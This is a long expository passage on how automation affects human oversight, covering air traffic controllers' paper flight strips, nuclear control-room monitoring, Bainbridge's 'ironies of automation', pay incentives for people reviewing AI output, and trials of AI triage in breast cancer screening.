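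The first is memory. Somebody had to take each new strip from the printer, fit it into a holder and decide where to put it, and Mackay argues that this made the controller register the flight. Controllers who took over a position usually touched every strip and rearranged some of them. Mackay thought rearranging them mattered more than the resulting order.

Strips also gave controllers a routine that held their attention. They continually checked each aircraft on the radar and then on the strips, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. Several distrusted tools that would take over this routine in heavy traffic, because they worried that the work would become more boring in light traffic and that they might stop paying attention (vigilance loss).

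Much of the coordination between controllers was silent. One controller at each position talked to pilots while another, the planning controller, organised the incoming traffic. If a new flight needed attention soon, the planning controller moved its strip to the edge of the first controller's vision. If it was urgent, the planning controller put the strip on top of the ones the first controller was using. When a busy position was split in two, whoever picked up a strip became responsible for that aircraft, and everyone could see who it was.

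Finally, strips helped students learn. Students usually took three years to qualify and wrote more than anyone else, partly to learn and partly to show they knew the rules. When two aircraft were in conflict, students touched each strip involved while working out what to do. Senior controllers questioned them after each session, and Mackay believed having to explain the work also kept the senior controllers aware of how they did it.

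Managers often knew little about how controllers used strips. A host at the Amsterdam approach centre said that controllers "never write on strips anymore", but 80 percent of the about 50 used strips he or she let the researchers take had writing on them. At Maastricht, where some sectors had given up paper strips, controllers ignored the electronic ones because the system rearranged them automatically. Instead, they all kept handwritten notes on the backs of old strips. One said that she didn't always reread her notes, but that writing them helped her remember what she had decided.

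These observations are only weak evidence that decisions would get worse without strips. Mackay noticed that controllers wrote most when traffic was moderate and very little when it became complex, though they kept touching the strips. A few senior controllers hardly wrote at all until just before the next team arrived. If writing were essential to good decisions, one might expect controllers to keep writing when the decisions were hardest. But their earlier writing may have allowed them to write less later, and observation alone can't settle which explanation is right.

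Mackay nevertheless predicted that radical changes to these practices were likely to cause "dangerous, perhaps fatal, situations". Mackay argued that the existing system was very safe and that strips contributed to its safety in ways nobody had measured. But radar, radio, long training and close-knit teams could also explain why it was safe, and controllers may have used paper for so many purposes because it was there. Potthast (2008), in *Ethnography of a Paper Strip*, cites earlier researchers who observed that people had designed the work around paper as well as adapting to it.

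Not every ethnographer concluded that the paper had to stay. Mackay proposed keeping paper strips and connecting them to the computer, but Berndtsson and Normark (1999), in *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, studied the Copenhagen centre and concluded that computerised strips could succeed if their designers preserved the ways controllers used strips to coordinate.

### Gluing the strips down

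The psychologists who tested the strips also had reasons to expect harm. Laboratory experiments had shown that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Other researchers had catalogued controllers' memory aids and found that the three most common were arranging strips, pushing them out of line and writing on them.

O.U. Vortac is a pen name shared by three University of Oklahoma psychologists, who did this research under contract to the FAA. With their co-authors, they recruited 20 FAA Academy instructors who had worked as en route controllers for an average of 6.7 years. Ten randomly chosen instructors controlled simulated traffic with normal strips. The other ten had strips that showed only 4 of the 31 fields, in holders that the researchers had glued together, and were not allowed to touch or write on them. They could still call up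 flight plans on the computer. These restrictions were more severe than anything the FAA had planned, so if handling strips mattered, the experiment had a good chance of showing an effect.

Each controller worked through two scenarios of about half an hour with medium traffic. In the first, an expert noted mistakes, asked for an unexpected handover briefing, and finally counted the instructions each aircraft still needed before leaving the sector. In the second, three pilots made requests before their aircraft had entered the sector. The controller could not grant these requests yet and had to remember to return to them. Halfway through, the researchers stopped the traffic and asked the controllers to turn away from the radar and mark the aircraft's positions on a map. The controllers then looked at the screen again and drew the path they expected each aircraft to take over the next ten minutes.

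| Measure | Normal strips | Glued strips | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's criticisms of control judgment, per controller | 2.1 | 2.0 | No |
| Traffic items covered properly in the briefing | 74% | 80% | No |
| Aircraft placed on the map with the right call sign | 30% | 44% | No |
| Time to answer a call from another centre | 23.1 seconds | 27.7 seconds | No |
| Delayed pilot requests granted | Fewer | More | Yes |
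| Turns the controller had foreseen | 14 of 27 | 16 of 20 | Yes |
| Route changes still to be made at the end | Fewer | 1.1 more | Only when tested separately |

Vortac and colleagues found that the two groups controlled traffic about equally well. The controllers with glued strips remembered more of the pilots' requests, even though they couldn't leave themselves reminders in the usual way. The researchers suggested that controllers who didn't have to maintain the strips had more attention for what was coming next. The results support the claim about freed attention, but not fully, because controllers with attention to spare should also have answered the telephone faster, and they didn't.

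The result for turns is less favourable to the glued strips than it looks. Controllers with glued strips drew 19 turns in advance and carried out 16 of them, while those with normal strips drew 15 and carried out 14. The groups differed more in turns that nobody had drawn, of which the normal group made 13 and the glued group made 4. Vortac and colleagues point out that the normal group may have been quicker to notice that an aircraft needed a new route. That would also fit the first scenario, in which the glued group had 1.1 more route changes left to make. For oversight, this possible delay in noticing problems deserves as much attention as the gain in memory.

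However, the evidence for that loss is weak. When the researchers tested changes of route, altitude and speed together, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. They reported the result for routes separately because even a small decline could matter in air traffic control. They also suggested that the controllers might have been slower because glued strips were new to them.

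The experiment was also too small to rule out substantial harm. With ten people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The expert's criticisms of control judgment would have had to rise from about two per controller to more than four for the experiment to detect the increase reliably. Vortac and colleagues reply that if the study had merely been too small to show that losing the normal strips did harm, the non-significant results would generally have favoured those strips, and they did not.

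The experiment left most of the ethnographers' claims untested. Each instructor worked alone, so there was no silent coordination between controllers for the glued strips to disrupt. All the instructors had learned the job with ordinary strips, so the experiment couldn't show whether a beginner would learn as well without them. Half an hour of steady traffic is also a poor test of attention on a quiet night. Mackay's controllers valued paper partly because they would still have it if the radar or the computer stopped working, but no equipment failed during the experiment.

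The experiment also removed the record-keeping without giving it to a machine. In a real electronic system, controllers would still have to enter some of the changes they used to write, so they might save less effort than the instructors did. The planned displays would have let controllers do more with the information than the glued strips allowed.

A later experiment tested how working controllers from the Atlanta centre managed with no strips at all (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996, *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*). The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) reported that without strips, they spent more time looking at the radar and called up more flight plans on the computer. Their performance and reported workload were no different, but they took longer to grant pilots' requests. The earlier improvement in handling requests may therefore have depended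 on controllers still being able to see the strips.

The Atlanta controllers had lost a source of information, but they knew what was missing and could get it with a few keystrokes. Reviewers who have to reconstruct a case from an AI's summary are worse off if they don't know what the summary leaves out or can't check quickly.

### Smaller strips in Minneapolis

Efforts to make the strips electronic went badly, and the next generation of control desks had little room for paper ones, so the FAA wanted to know whether controllers could manage with smaller strips. Durso, Truitt and colleagues (1998) tested this with 20 pairs of controllers from the Minneapolis centre in *Reduced Flight Progress Strips in En Route ATC Mixed Environments*. Francis Durso is one of the three psychologists behind the name Vortac, so this test also came from researchers who had previously found little harm.

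Each pair of controllers worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with normal 8-inch strips and one with 5-inch strips that left out several fields. They could write on both kinds. On the normal strips, each pair wrote about 320 times per scenario, or more than six times a minute, which was a lot of wasted effort if the writing was useless.

Some of the airspace had no radar coverage. Controllers there have to work out where aircraft are from flight plans and pilots' reports, so they depend much more on the strips. In the earlier experiments, radar tracked all the flights continuously.

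With the smaller strips, the controllers did worse with flights that weren't on radar. Experts' criticisms of how they kept these flights apart rose from 0.55 to 1.20 per scenario for the controller who talked to pilots, and from 0.15 to 0.75 for the other member of the pair. For flights on radar, criticisms hardly changed, at 0.40 and 0.45 for the first controller and none for the second. About five non-radar flights still needed instructions at the end, compared with four with normal strips, although that difference was only marginally significant. The number of radar flights still needing instructions was the same.

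The controllers rated their own performance about the same with both kinds of strip. Durso and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the controllers did so little to compensate. Of the 12 behaviours the researchers counted for the controller who talked to pilots, only pointing at the radar screen became more common. An organisation could therefore miss the problem if it relied on overseers to report when a new tool made their work worse.

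Controllers who talked to pilots reported more effort and frustration with the small strips, and 60 percent of all the controllers thought they could safely handle less traffic. They disliked the strips and found them hard to read, but they didn't rate their own work lower. Asking people whether a tool makes the job harder may therefore reveal more than asking how well they did.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The small strips arrived later because staff had to convert each one from a normal strip by computer during the scenario, and the controllers had never used them before. The experts could see which strips each pair had. The researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident, and they deliberately made the scenarios more dependent on strips than ordinary traffic. Still, the concentration of problems in non-radar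 flights is hard to explain by chance or by dislike of the new strips alone.

The small strips left controllers less room to write, but they also had smaller print, fewer fields and grey shading in place of red ink, so the results can't show that writing itself helped. Much of the trouble was in finding the right strip. For the controller who talked to pilots, the experts recorded 7.65 criticisms of this per scenario with small strips, compared with 3.15 with normal ones.

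Careful designers can still remove information that matters. The experienced controllers who decided which information to leave out were cautious. They kept the aircraft's speed, for example, although only one of them considered it important. But they removed the times at the previous and next points on the route, which were the only times on the strip for flights arriving from Canada. Their rule for what was safe to leave out worked for most flights but failed for this recognisable group.

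The FAA also had the option of letting controllers decide for themselves. *Reduced posting and marking of flight progress strips* (Truitt, Durso and colleagues, 2000) tested a procedure that allowed this at the Cleveland and Jacksonville centres. The controllers removed more strips and wrote on them less, with no effect on their performance or reported workload, and they didn't call up more flight plans to compensate. Controllers who may discard strips can keep the ones for difficult flights, whereas a designer who shrinks every strip has to decide in advance what will matter. Strips are also more useful in some workplaces than in others. *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic* (Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, 2004) found that some uses depended on the altitude of the sector, the number of staff and how the team cooperated.

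### After the paper went

Controllers in many places have since given up paper. In London, the British air traffic service NATS introduced a digital tool called EXCDS to replace it. In *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017), NATS acknowledged that handling strips had become "deeply ingrained" in how controllers thought and moved, and said that the change would require retraining and simulator tests. It expected electronic coordination to reduce time-consuming telephone calls. But the system would have to show everyone clearly what they had and hadn't agreed, as the ethnographers had said strips did. These were plans, so they are evidence that NATS took the problem seriously but don't show that it solved it.

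Stephan Huber, Johanna Gramlich and Tobias Grundgeiger later studied controllers in European lower-airspace centres that had already changed to digital strips, to find out what had happened to the radical change in working practices that earlier ethnographers had expected. The University of Würzburg's *PsyErgo auf der ACM CSCW 2020* (2020) summarises their findings. Recording decisions was faster, although radio traffic remained a heavy load. Controllers still relied on tacit information from radio conversations, which they combined with clues scattered across several displays. Some of their decisions went beyond the standard procedure.

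So these controllers still used judgment after the paper strips were gone, and found at least some of what they needed elsewhere. The study can't show how good that judgment was, because Huber and colleagues interviewed and observed controllers in their current workplaces, without a comparison group or a record of how the same people had made decisions when they used paper.

People may use a routine step that the work doesn't depend on, and the step may take more effort than it is worth. The experiments suggest that experienced controllers could do without much of the strip handling when radar and a computer gave them what they needed. They also suggest that changing a routine step is riskier in cases where it is the only source of information. An organisation that wants to automate such a step should test those cases separately, because good results in the other cases can hide the damage.

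The United States is still switching to digital strips. AVweb's *Electronic Flight Strips Introduced at DCA Tower* reports that controllers at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport have begun using them instead of paper. The new system is meant to improve coordination and information sharing. Tower controllers can also look out of the window, so results from en route centres may not apply to them. Comparing their decisions before and after the change would be more informative than another description of how they used paper strips, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

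## Nuclear control rooms: what operators do when nothing is wrong

Automation already does much of the routine work in a nuclear power plant. *Supporting Human Performance in Operations* (Lane and Davey, 2006) describes how it holds processes at the settings operators choose, alerts operators to abnormalities, and shuts the plant down when safety requires. During normal running, much of the operators' work is watching. The watching itself is the step that looks routine here, whereas for air traffic controllers it was writing on strips while they watched.

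In one guide, the US Department of Energy tells control staff to scan their panels often, look for trends and respond promptly to alarms. A computer can scan panels all night without fatigue, but monitoring involves more than scanning. If it didn't, a plant could automate it and keep its staff for emergencies.

### Field studies of normal running

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, studied what this watching consists of. They visited two Canadian plants, one with an older, almost entirely analogue control room and one with slightly more computer technology. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), an earlier paper on the fieldwork, reports that they observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours. They wanted to know whether monitoring a calm plant is a vigilance task, in which a person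 waits for a rare signal against a quiet background.

Su and Yurcik (2005) explain in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* that at any moment some instruments or components were broken, missing or under repair. The same alarm could mean that a component had failed or that somebody was repairing it. Roth, O'Hara and colleagues write in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that displays often gave operators no normal value to compare a reading with and little help in recalling recent ones. Operators could usually see that something had changed, but struggled to decide which of the many changes mattered.

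Roth and colleagues give an example from another plant, which O'Hara and Luckas studied in 1993. Any of 17 signals set off the alarm for a tripped (stopped) diesel generator. During an emergency, only three of the conditions behind those signals would stop the generator, but the other 14 still set off the alarm. An operator who took the alarm literally could therefore think a running generator had stopped.

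Operators responded to the noise by modifying the control room. They reduced meaningless changes, made important readings stand out, and created information the designers had not provided. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes this as completing the designers' work.

One strategy was to create a new alarm. Suppose an operator has to fill a tank over the next hour, and its only alarm sounds when the tank is about to overflow. If the system allows it, the operator can lower the alarm setting to the level where filling should stop. The alarm then marks a step in the operator's plan, and the operator can attend to something else until it sounds. But an operator who forgets to restore the old setting will leave the next shift with a nuisance alarm.

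Operators also left themselves reminders. Some readings appeared on paper chart recorders behind small doors in the panel, and an operator concerned about a reading could leave that recorder's door open. The open door stood out from the row of closed ones, like a flight strip pushed out of line.

At the plant that O'Hara and Luckas studied, staff had put a large sign on the panel to remind operators that they had one minute to stop the reactor's coolant pumps if the pumps lost two kinds of seal protection. The operators suggested that engineers look into automating the task. They had no general objection to giving work to machines, and this task had a clear rule and left very little time for thought.

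Mumaw and colleagues describe monitoring as active problem solving because operators had to work out what a reading meant before they could decide what to do about it. Besides comparing each number with a limit, operators asked whether it made sense given the current repairs, the readings on related instruments and what the previous shift had told them. They read logs, talked to staff elsewhere in the plant and walked through it themselves for context on what they saw on the panels. A reading that would otherwise be worrying could be expected when a pump was out of service. Fixed limits can't capture that difference, although software with an accurate record of every repair might capture some of it.

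*How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) repeated the observations in a newer, computer-based control room, with 11 operators and about 88 hours. The operators used many of the same strategies but usually carried them out in different ways, so the strategies are less likely to have been just habits left over from old equipment. An earlier paper on the same plant, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, adds that operators managed their workload to stay within what they could handle, so some of their inventions may have been ways to watch less.

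All these studies describe how operators monitor but do not measure how well they do it. The researchers did not count missed faults or compare these operators with others who watched passively. Roth and colleagues say that field observation works best where people reveal their reasoning by talking to one another, so it may reveal little about a lone operator on a quiet night. Having an observer in the room may also make operators more alert than usual.

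A machine may still be able to do a step that takes hidden skill. In a 1988 study, Roth and Woods examined how operators controlled the water supply to the steam generators while starting up a plant. The written procedure was a clear sequence of easy steps, yet the plant often shut itself down because the water level went out of range. A change in flow could move the level in the opposite direction from what an operator would expect, the flow instruments were inaccurate at low power, and three operators had to anticipate one another's actions. The study supports the ethnographers' view that written procedures leave out skilled work, but it also contributed to moves to automate the task.

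### Paper mill operators moved to screens

The nuclear operators could still walk through the plant. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp and paper mills where managers had moved operators from the plant floor to control rooms with computer screens. Before the move, some had judged the moisture of a roll of pulp by slapping it, or the condition of paper by the static electricity they felt in their hair. One boiler operator used to listen to the boiler and judge the fire by its colour. The operator told Zuboff, "Now I only have numbers to go by," and was frightened of the boiler as a result.

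Zuboff called the old ability action-centred skill, because workers acquired and used it through physical contact with the process. They now had to learn "intellective" skill instead, which meant working out from figures on a screen what was happening in equipment they could no longer see, forming a theory about the cause, and testing it against other figures. The screens also showed them information that they could never have got from their senses. At one mill, operators who were given current cost figures used them to find cheaper ways to run the process.

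This is context loss with partial compensation, because the mills replaced one source of knowledge with another that operators needed time and training to use. Zuboff relied on interviews and observation, so the book doesn't show whether operators caught more faults before or after the move. These operators had also spent years on the floor and could picture the equipment that a number referred to. Somebody who started at the screen would have had to learn about the equipment another way.

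### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process control and aircraft. It amounts to the following argument:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest.
2. People must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
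3. People can't watch effectively for long when very little happens.
4. To take over well, they need practised skills and a current picture of the process, and automation removes many of the occasions for getting either.
5. Automation therefore leaves people with the work they are least prepared to do, and the problem gets worse as failures become rarer.

Keeping the difficult decisions for people, as the usual split does, doesn't help if the easy work was what prepared them. Bainbridge noted that operators often came in a quarter to half an hour before taking over a process, to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to intervene suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also pointed out that many operators of automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

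The first premise is weaker than it was in 1983, because AI can now learn tasks that no designer knows how to specify. The main evidence for the third comes from vigilance research. The fourth implies that skills will decay, and researchers have since measured this in colonoscopy.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Apart from this effect of time, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage missed 7 percent of the tools when half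 the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) is closer to supervising a machine. Participants did two manual tasks on a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when watching the system was their only task, so the main problem was not their eyesight or patience. They had learned, usually correctly, that they could safely look elsewhere.

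These experiments support the third premise for people who have little to do but wait, or who have other work and a machine they trust. They fit the nuclear plants less well, because operators there had plenty to interpret and looked for ways to stay involved. But the noise that made their work difficult may also have kept them attentive. An AI system that filtered out every meaningless alarm would make their work easier, but also more like watching Mackworth's dial. This is a conjecture, since none of the field studies observed operators with a display that clean.

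Bainbridge did not think that making people record readings would keep them attentive, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. This is a reason for caution about Mackay's defence of writing on flight strips. It also suggests that the nuclear operators' inventions may be more useful than a compulsory log, because an operator who moves an alarm setting has to decide what is worth knowing.

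### Can better displays and alarms restore what was lost?

People are bad at watching for rare events, so engineers can leave that monitoring to alarms and design displays that help operators understand the process. Bainbridge also recommended alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails.

There is good evidence that displays can help. Roth and colleagues cite several studies in which displays organised around a plant's goals and physical limits improved performance, especially when operators had to diagnose something abnormal. In a study for the NRC, researchers observed crews in simulated disturbances after a conventional control room had gained computerised procedures, an advanced alarm system and graphic displays. The new systems supported the crews' performance and reduced their workload. A small change to an alarm may also matter. In *A study on trust in alarms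 in a nuclear power plant microworld* (2015), students did better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones.

Designers have also removed useful information by accident. Older control rooms had panels of alarm tiles, each in a fixed place, and the pattern of lit tiles showed operators which systems had problems. Some early computer systems replaced the tiles with a scrolling list of messages. The list showed only a few alarms at once, in no fixed position, so operators could no longer see the pattern. Roth and colleagues say the designers had not realized how much operators used the tiles to assess the whole plant.

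Screens add work because operators monitoring a plant through them also have to find and retrieve the information, as O'Hara, Brown and colleagues explain in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*. Good displays can restore much of the context that designers know operators need, which is a strong reason to watch operators before replacing their equipment. The simulator results are weaker evidence about attention, because a crew in a training simulator expects something to go wrong, while a crew on an ordinary night shift has good reason to expect that nothing will.

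### Paying people to look for rare errors

Low attention could be a sensible response to pay as well as a mental failure. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which oversight becomes more expensive as AI improves. When the output is nearly always correct, a reviewer does the same tiring work but finds fewer errors, so an employer has to pay more to make the effort worthwhile. The employer may prefer to delay adopting the AI, use it with no oversight, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

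Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, state a more general version mathematically. The AI is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which has a cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability:

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If the employer pays a reward R for each right answer, extra effort raises the worker's expected pay only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. The worker stops adding effort when R × p × q′(e) = c′(e), where q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves detection and c′(e) is how much it adds to the worker's cost.

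In a simple case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in dollars. The worker then chooses e = R × p. An effort of one half catches half the errors and costs the worker 12.5 cents. To get that effort, the employer must pay the following amounts.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Reward per right answer | Expected pay per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $5 | $4.75 |
| 1 in 100 | $50 | $49.75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $499.75 |

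Almost all of this money rewards the worker for answers the AI got right by itself. More complicated formulas based on accuracy don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though the minimum they establish for the general case rises much more slowly than the pay in the table.

The result assumes that the employer can't see effort and pays only for accuracy, that the worker cares only about pay and effort and knows how often the AI fails, and that pay can't fall below zero. Without that limit on pay, the employer in the last row could pay a small fixed wage and fine the worker $500 for each missed error. The worker would make the same effort, and the expected fine would be only 25 cents per case. Few employers can fine a reviewer $500 over a task worth cents, but a nuclear operator who neglects the panels could lose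 their career. The paradox should therefore be weaker in licensed professions than among people who label data for a few cents an item.

The field studies also raise doubts about the assumption that workers care only about pay and effort. Operators made the effort to set up reminders and new alarms without getting a bonus for each fault they caught. Self-interest could explain some of these devices, since they saved effort later, but it is harder to explain why operators walked through a plant to understand it better. The Wharton article argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it is an untested assumption in the model.

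Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with lower-quality AI. The result offers some support for the incentive model, but it also fits the older finding that people stop checking a machine they trust, whatever they are paid.

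Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's answers. If the employer plants an error in one case out of 20 and pays the worker $10 for each one caught, the worker in the example again chooses an effort of one half. The expected bonus is 25 cents per case, however reliable the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or workers will learn to spot only the fakes. Airport screening machines already insert pictures of weapons into images of luggage, but a false reading in a working reactor could provoke a dangerous response. A nuclear plant would have to use a simulator instead, where operators know they are being tested.

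### Judgment without constant monitoring

The Wharton article recommends that organisations "redesign roles around judgment, not constant monitoring". It argues that people add most value by deciding whether to trust the AI, and should not have to check everything. It also advises organisations to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check its work.

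The field studies support part of this. Good operators decided which readings deserved attention and arranged the panel so that they could ignore the rest. An employer who demanded equal attention to hundreds of indicators would probably pay more for worse monitoring.

But operators knew what to ignore because they had been watching. They knew which instrument was faulty, which alarm belonged to a repair and which level had been drifting since the morning. Deciding whether to trust an alarm depends on this knowledge, and a person who arrives only when the AI asks for a decision would have to reconstruct it. The recommendation assumes that monitoring is work an organisation can remove from the job, but the field studies suggest that some of the operators' judgment comes from monitoring.

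*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports a similar result from an experiment on choosing driving routes. When an expert system that had been choosing the routes failed, people who had relied on it decided more slowly and understood the situation less well than people who had been choosing for themselves. These effects were smaller for people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss of understanding to the change from active to passive work, which suggests that keeping a person in front of the screen isn't enough either.

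Nuclear plants are under pressure to have each operator oversee more work. Idaho National Laboratory has evaluated a plan to reduce running costs by having one operator supervise many plant activities remotely. Better sensors and clear instructions might make up for the operator having less contact with each activity. Researchers could test this by having some crews monitor a simulated plant for several hours before a fault, while others arrive when the AI calls them and read its summary. The test should include faults that the AI doesn't detect, because in those cases the second group wouldn't be called.

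## Breast cancer screening: letting AI sort the scans

Radiologists who read screening mammograms, the X-rays that check women without symptoms for breast cancer, also spend most of their time on normal cases. In Germany they interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But their mistakes are easier to count than a control-room operator's, because many of the cancers they miss come to light within a year or two. Researchers in Sweden used these later diagnoses in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, and its results are the best evidence that AI can take over part of an oversight job without harming people's judgment in the rest.

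### Two readers for every scan

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a discussion or another reader usually decides whether to call the woman back for tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. In the Danish screening described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the second reader is usually senior, and the most experienced radiologist settles disagreements.

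Double reading catches cancers that one person would miss. It also takes up two specialists' time for every healthy woman, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could decide which scans needed the second reader. It used a commercial system called Transpara, which looks for soft-tissue lesions and for calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Transpara calculates raw scores between 0 and 98 for a scan, then converts the highest into an overall score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of scans get each overall score. Scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk.

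Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Lång and colleagues (2023), who published the interim results, add that the radiologists could see the risk score of every scan, but saw marks only on scans that scored 8 or more.

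A radiologist therefore still read every scan, including those the AI rated safest, so sorting errors as defined here could not occur. The AI decided which scans got a second reader and highlighted particular spots, but people made every decision about whom to recall.

Radiologists did fewer readings because most scans no longer got a second one. Out of 100 scans, about 90 needed one reading and 10 needed two, so radiologists did about 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the actual reduction was 44.3 percent in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Sorting scans this way would not reduce the number of readings in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

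### What the trial found

Researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They then counted interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same women.

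| Measure | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity can be calculated from the first two rows. With AI, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers, or 80.5 percent. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and because specificity was the same, it did not lead to more false alarms.

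Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but this could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate was no more than 20 percent higher with AI, and narrowly did. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the researchers present these counts only as description.

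AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain most of the gain. But Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

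Figures from routine use are similar, though the comparisons are weaker because they were not randomised. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling almost the same share of women. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and the reading workload fell by a third.

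So radiologists who did far fewer readings found at least as many cancers. The reason is less clear, because MASAI introduced the sorting and the marks together. They may have had more attention for the riskiest scans, which would fit the claim about freed attention. Or the marks may have shown them cancers they would have overlooked even when rested.

A British trial called EDITH should help separate these explanations. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November. The EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes three groups totalling 660,000 women. One group gets ordinary double reading. In another, AI checks for missed cancers after a person has read the scan. In the third, AI sorts the scans before anyone reads them, much as in MASAI. In all three groups, a person will look at every image.

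### Letting AI clear scans alone

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, have tested letting AI clear some scans without a radiologist, a step that MASAI avoided. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes their study of 31,301 women, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. Under the AI strategy, scans that Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

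This reduced the reading workload by 63.6 percent. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, or seven more women per 1,000. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

Radiologists also double-read every scan in the usual way, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women. This made the comparison fairer and protected women whose cancers the AI missed. But radiologists still read the easy scans, so even this study can't show how they would perform if they stopped reading them.

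Total detection can rise even when AI sorts some scans wrongly, because the extra cancers found among the scans it rates high-risk may outnumber those missed among the scans it clears. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study that estimated these losses directly. Moshina and colleagues applied AI to 30,724 past tomosynthesis scans. If radiologists had read only the scans the AI rated high-risk, they would have had about 70 percent less to read, and screening would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers it originally found.

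That loss is small compared with the quarter of cancers that ordinary double reading missed in MASAI, but it would add to the cancers readers already miss. The AI might make up for it by flagging other cancers. The estimate also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as well as they did when easy ones were mixed in.

Radiologists might read the remaining scans better. Under the Córdoba strategy, they would find cancer in about 20 of every 1,000 women whose scans they read, compared with about 6 under ordinary reading. If people miss common targets less often, as in the luggage experiments, removing easy cases could reduce vigilance loss. Filtering out a nuclear plant's meaningless alarms might increase it, because an operator with few alarms would mostly wait, while a radiologist would still have to make a decision about every scan.

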